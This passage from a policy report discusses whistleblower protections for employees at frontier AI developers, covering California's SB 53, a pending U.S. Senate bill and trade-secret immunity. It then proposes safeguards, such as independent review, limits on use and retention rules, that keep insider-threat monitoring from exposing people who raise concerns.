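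That July, OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and disputed his description of its security. The document isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it was sensitive. OpenAI might have had a genuine complaint about it and also welcomed a reason to dismiss a critic. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, other employees learned that someone who warned the board about theft had lost his job within about a year, and some may have decided to keep quiet.

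A dispute from January 2026 is just as hard to resolve. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, not for her objections. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues point out that employees can almost never prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

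### What California protects

Under the Labor Code provisions of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report. If the employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

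SB 53 protects employees who report concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate, but not those who go to journalists or outside researchers. If Aschenbrenner had written his memo in 2026, it might have been protected, at least if he had good reason to think that OpenAI was breaking its published security commitments. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law makes a developer's main duties legally binding, so reporting a breach of them qualifies. Sending a document to outside researchers for comment would probably not have been protected.

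The law also covers few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. Only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents now qualify, so an engineer who sees a danger in another team's work may not. The amendments also removed contractors, according to a California Assembly analysis. Contractors can see serious problems too, as Anthropic's lapse with Claude Mythos Preview suggests, because it began with access the company had given to a contractor. Older state law protects a wider range of employees, but mainly when they report something illegal.

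Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company updates the employee every month and informs its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report, at least every quarter. This avoids the problem with reporting lines at Nvidia.

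Workplace monitoring can reveal who filed an anonymous complaint. If a company logs every page its staff open, the security team can look up who visited the reporting form on the day a complaint arrived. A service run by an outside firm, which staff can reach from their own phones, would be safer. The company should also forbid searches meant to identify anyone who complains anonymously, and have someone outside the security team check that nobody has run one.

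### Federal proposals

Federal law has no general protection for people who warn about AI risks. However, federal trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The immunity doesn't cover every copy an employee makes along the way, and a thief could pretend to be gathering evidence. Ding told Google's investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work. The number of documents and where they were sent can help distinguish a whistleblower from a thief. Ten pages sent to a lawyer are easier to explain than 1,000 files in a personal account used to pitch to investors.

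A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would directly protect employees who report security failures that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal advanced AI technology. A memo like Aschenbrenner's would fit that description well. The Republican Chuck Grassley and five senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, but the bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Grassley argues that AI companies' confidentiality and severance agreements discourage people from coming forward, and 22 organisations have backed the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

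*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader, more recent bills that would create a federal regulator for advanced AI. None would override stronger state laws, so California's protections would probably survive if one passed.

### Safeguards for monitoring programmes

A company can promise in writing to use monitoring data only to detect theft, leaks and sabotage. This is easy to do, and in the EU it may help keep a system within the exclusion for protecting company assets. But staff can't easily check whether the company keeps the promise, and "security" is broad enough that a manager might argue that an employee who criticises the company on social media is a security risk. A list of forbidden uses, such as tracking union activity or identifying a journalist's source, is harder to reinterpret.

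Managers shouldn't see insider-threat alerts about their staff or use them to decide pay and promotion. Otherwise an engineer who works odd hours could lose a bonus over an alert that an analyst had already closed. This separation is hard to maintain in a small team, where a manager will notice that someone suddenly needs approval to copy files. There also has to be an exception when an investigation finds real misconduct.

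A company could require analysts to get approval from someone outside the security team, such as a privacy officer or an outside lawyer, before they read a named person's messages. This applies two-person control to the people who do the monitoring. It is probably the best protection for whistleblowers, because the reviewer can stop a search that turns up contact with a regulator. The reviewer must not report to executives who might be named in a complaint. Because review takes time, the company could let analysts pause a large transfer immediately and require approval only for what they do next.

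A right to appeal lets employees correct mistakes that no reviewer would notice, since they may know about a deadline or a change of role that isn't in the logs. They can use it only if they know what the company has done to them. But telling a suspect too early could lead them to destroy evidence, as Chen Wei-chieh did in the TSMC case, so the company could delay the notice for a fixed period if the independent reviewer agrees, and then tell the employee even if it found nothing.

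Deleting old data reduces the risk that it will leak or embarrass innocent people, but Google could trace Ding's main uploads only because it still had the old logs. It may be best to set different rules for different records. A company could keep logs of who copied its most sensitive files for two or three years, delete risk scores and closed alerts within a few months, and never store private messages that an analyst opened by mistake. It would need to keep the records of an open appeal or a whistleblower's complaint until the case was over, because the employee may need them as evidence.
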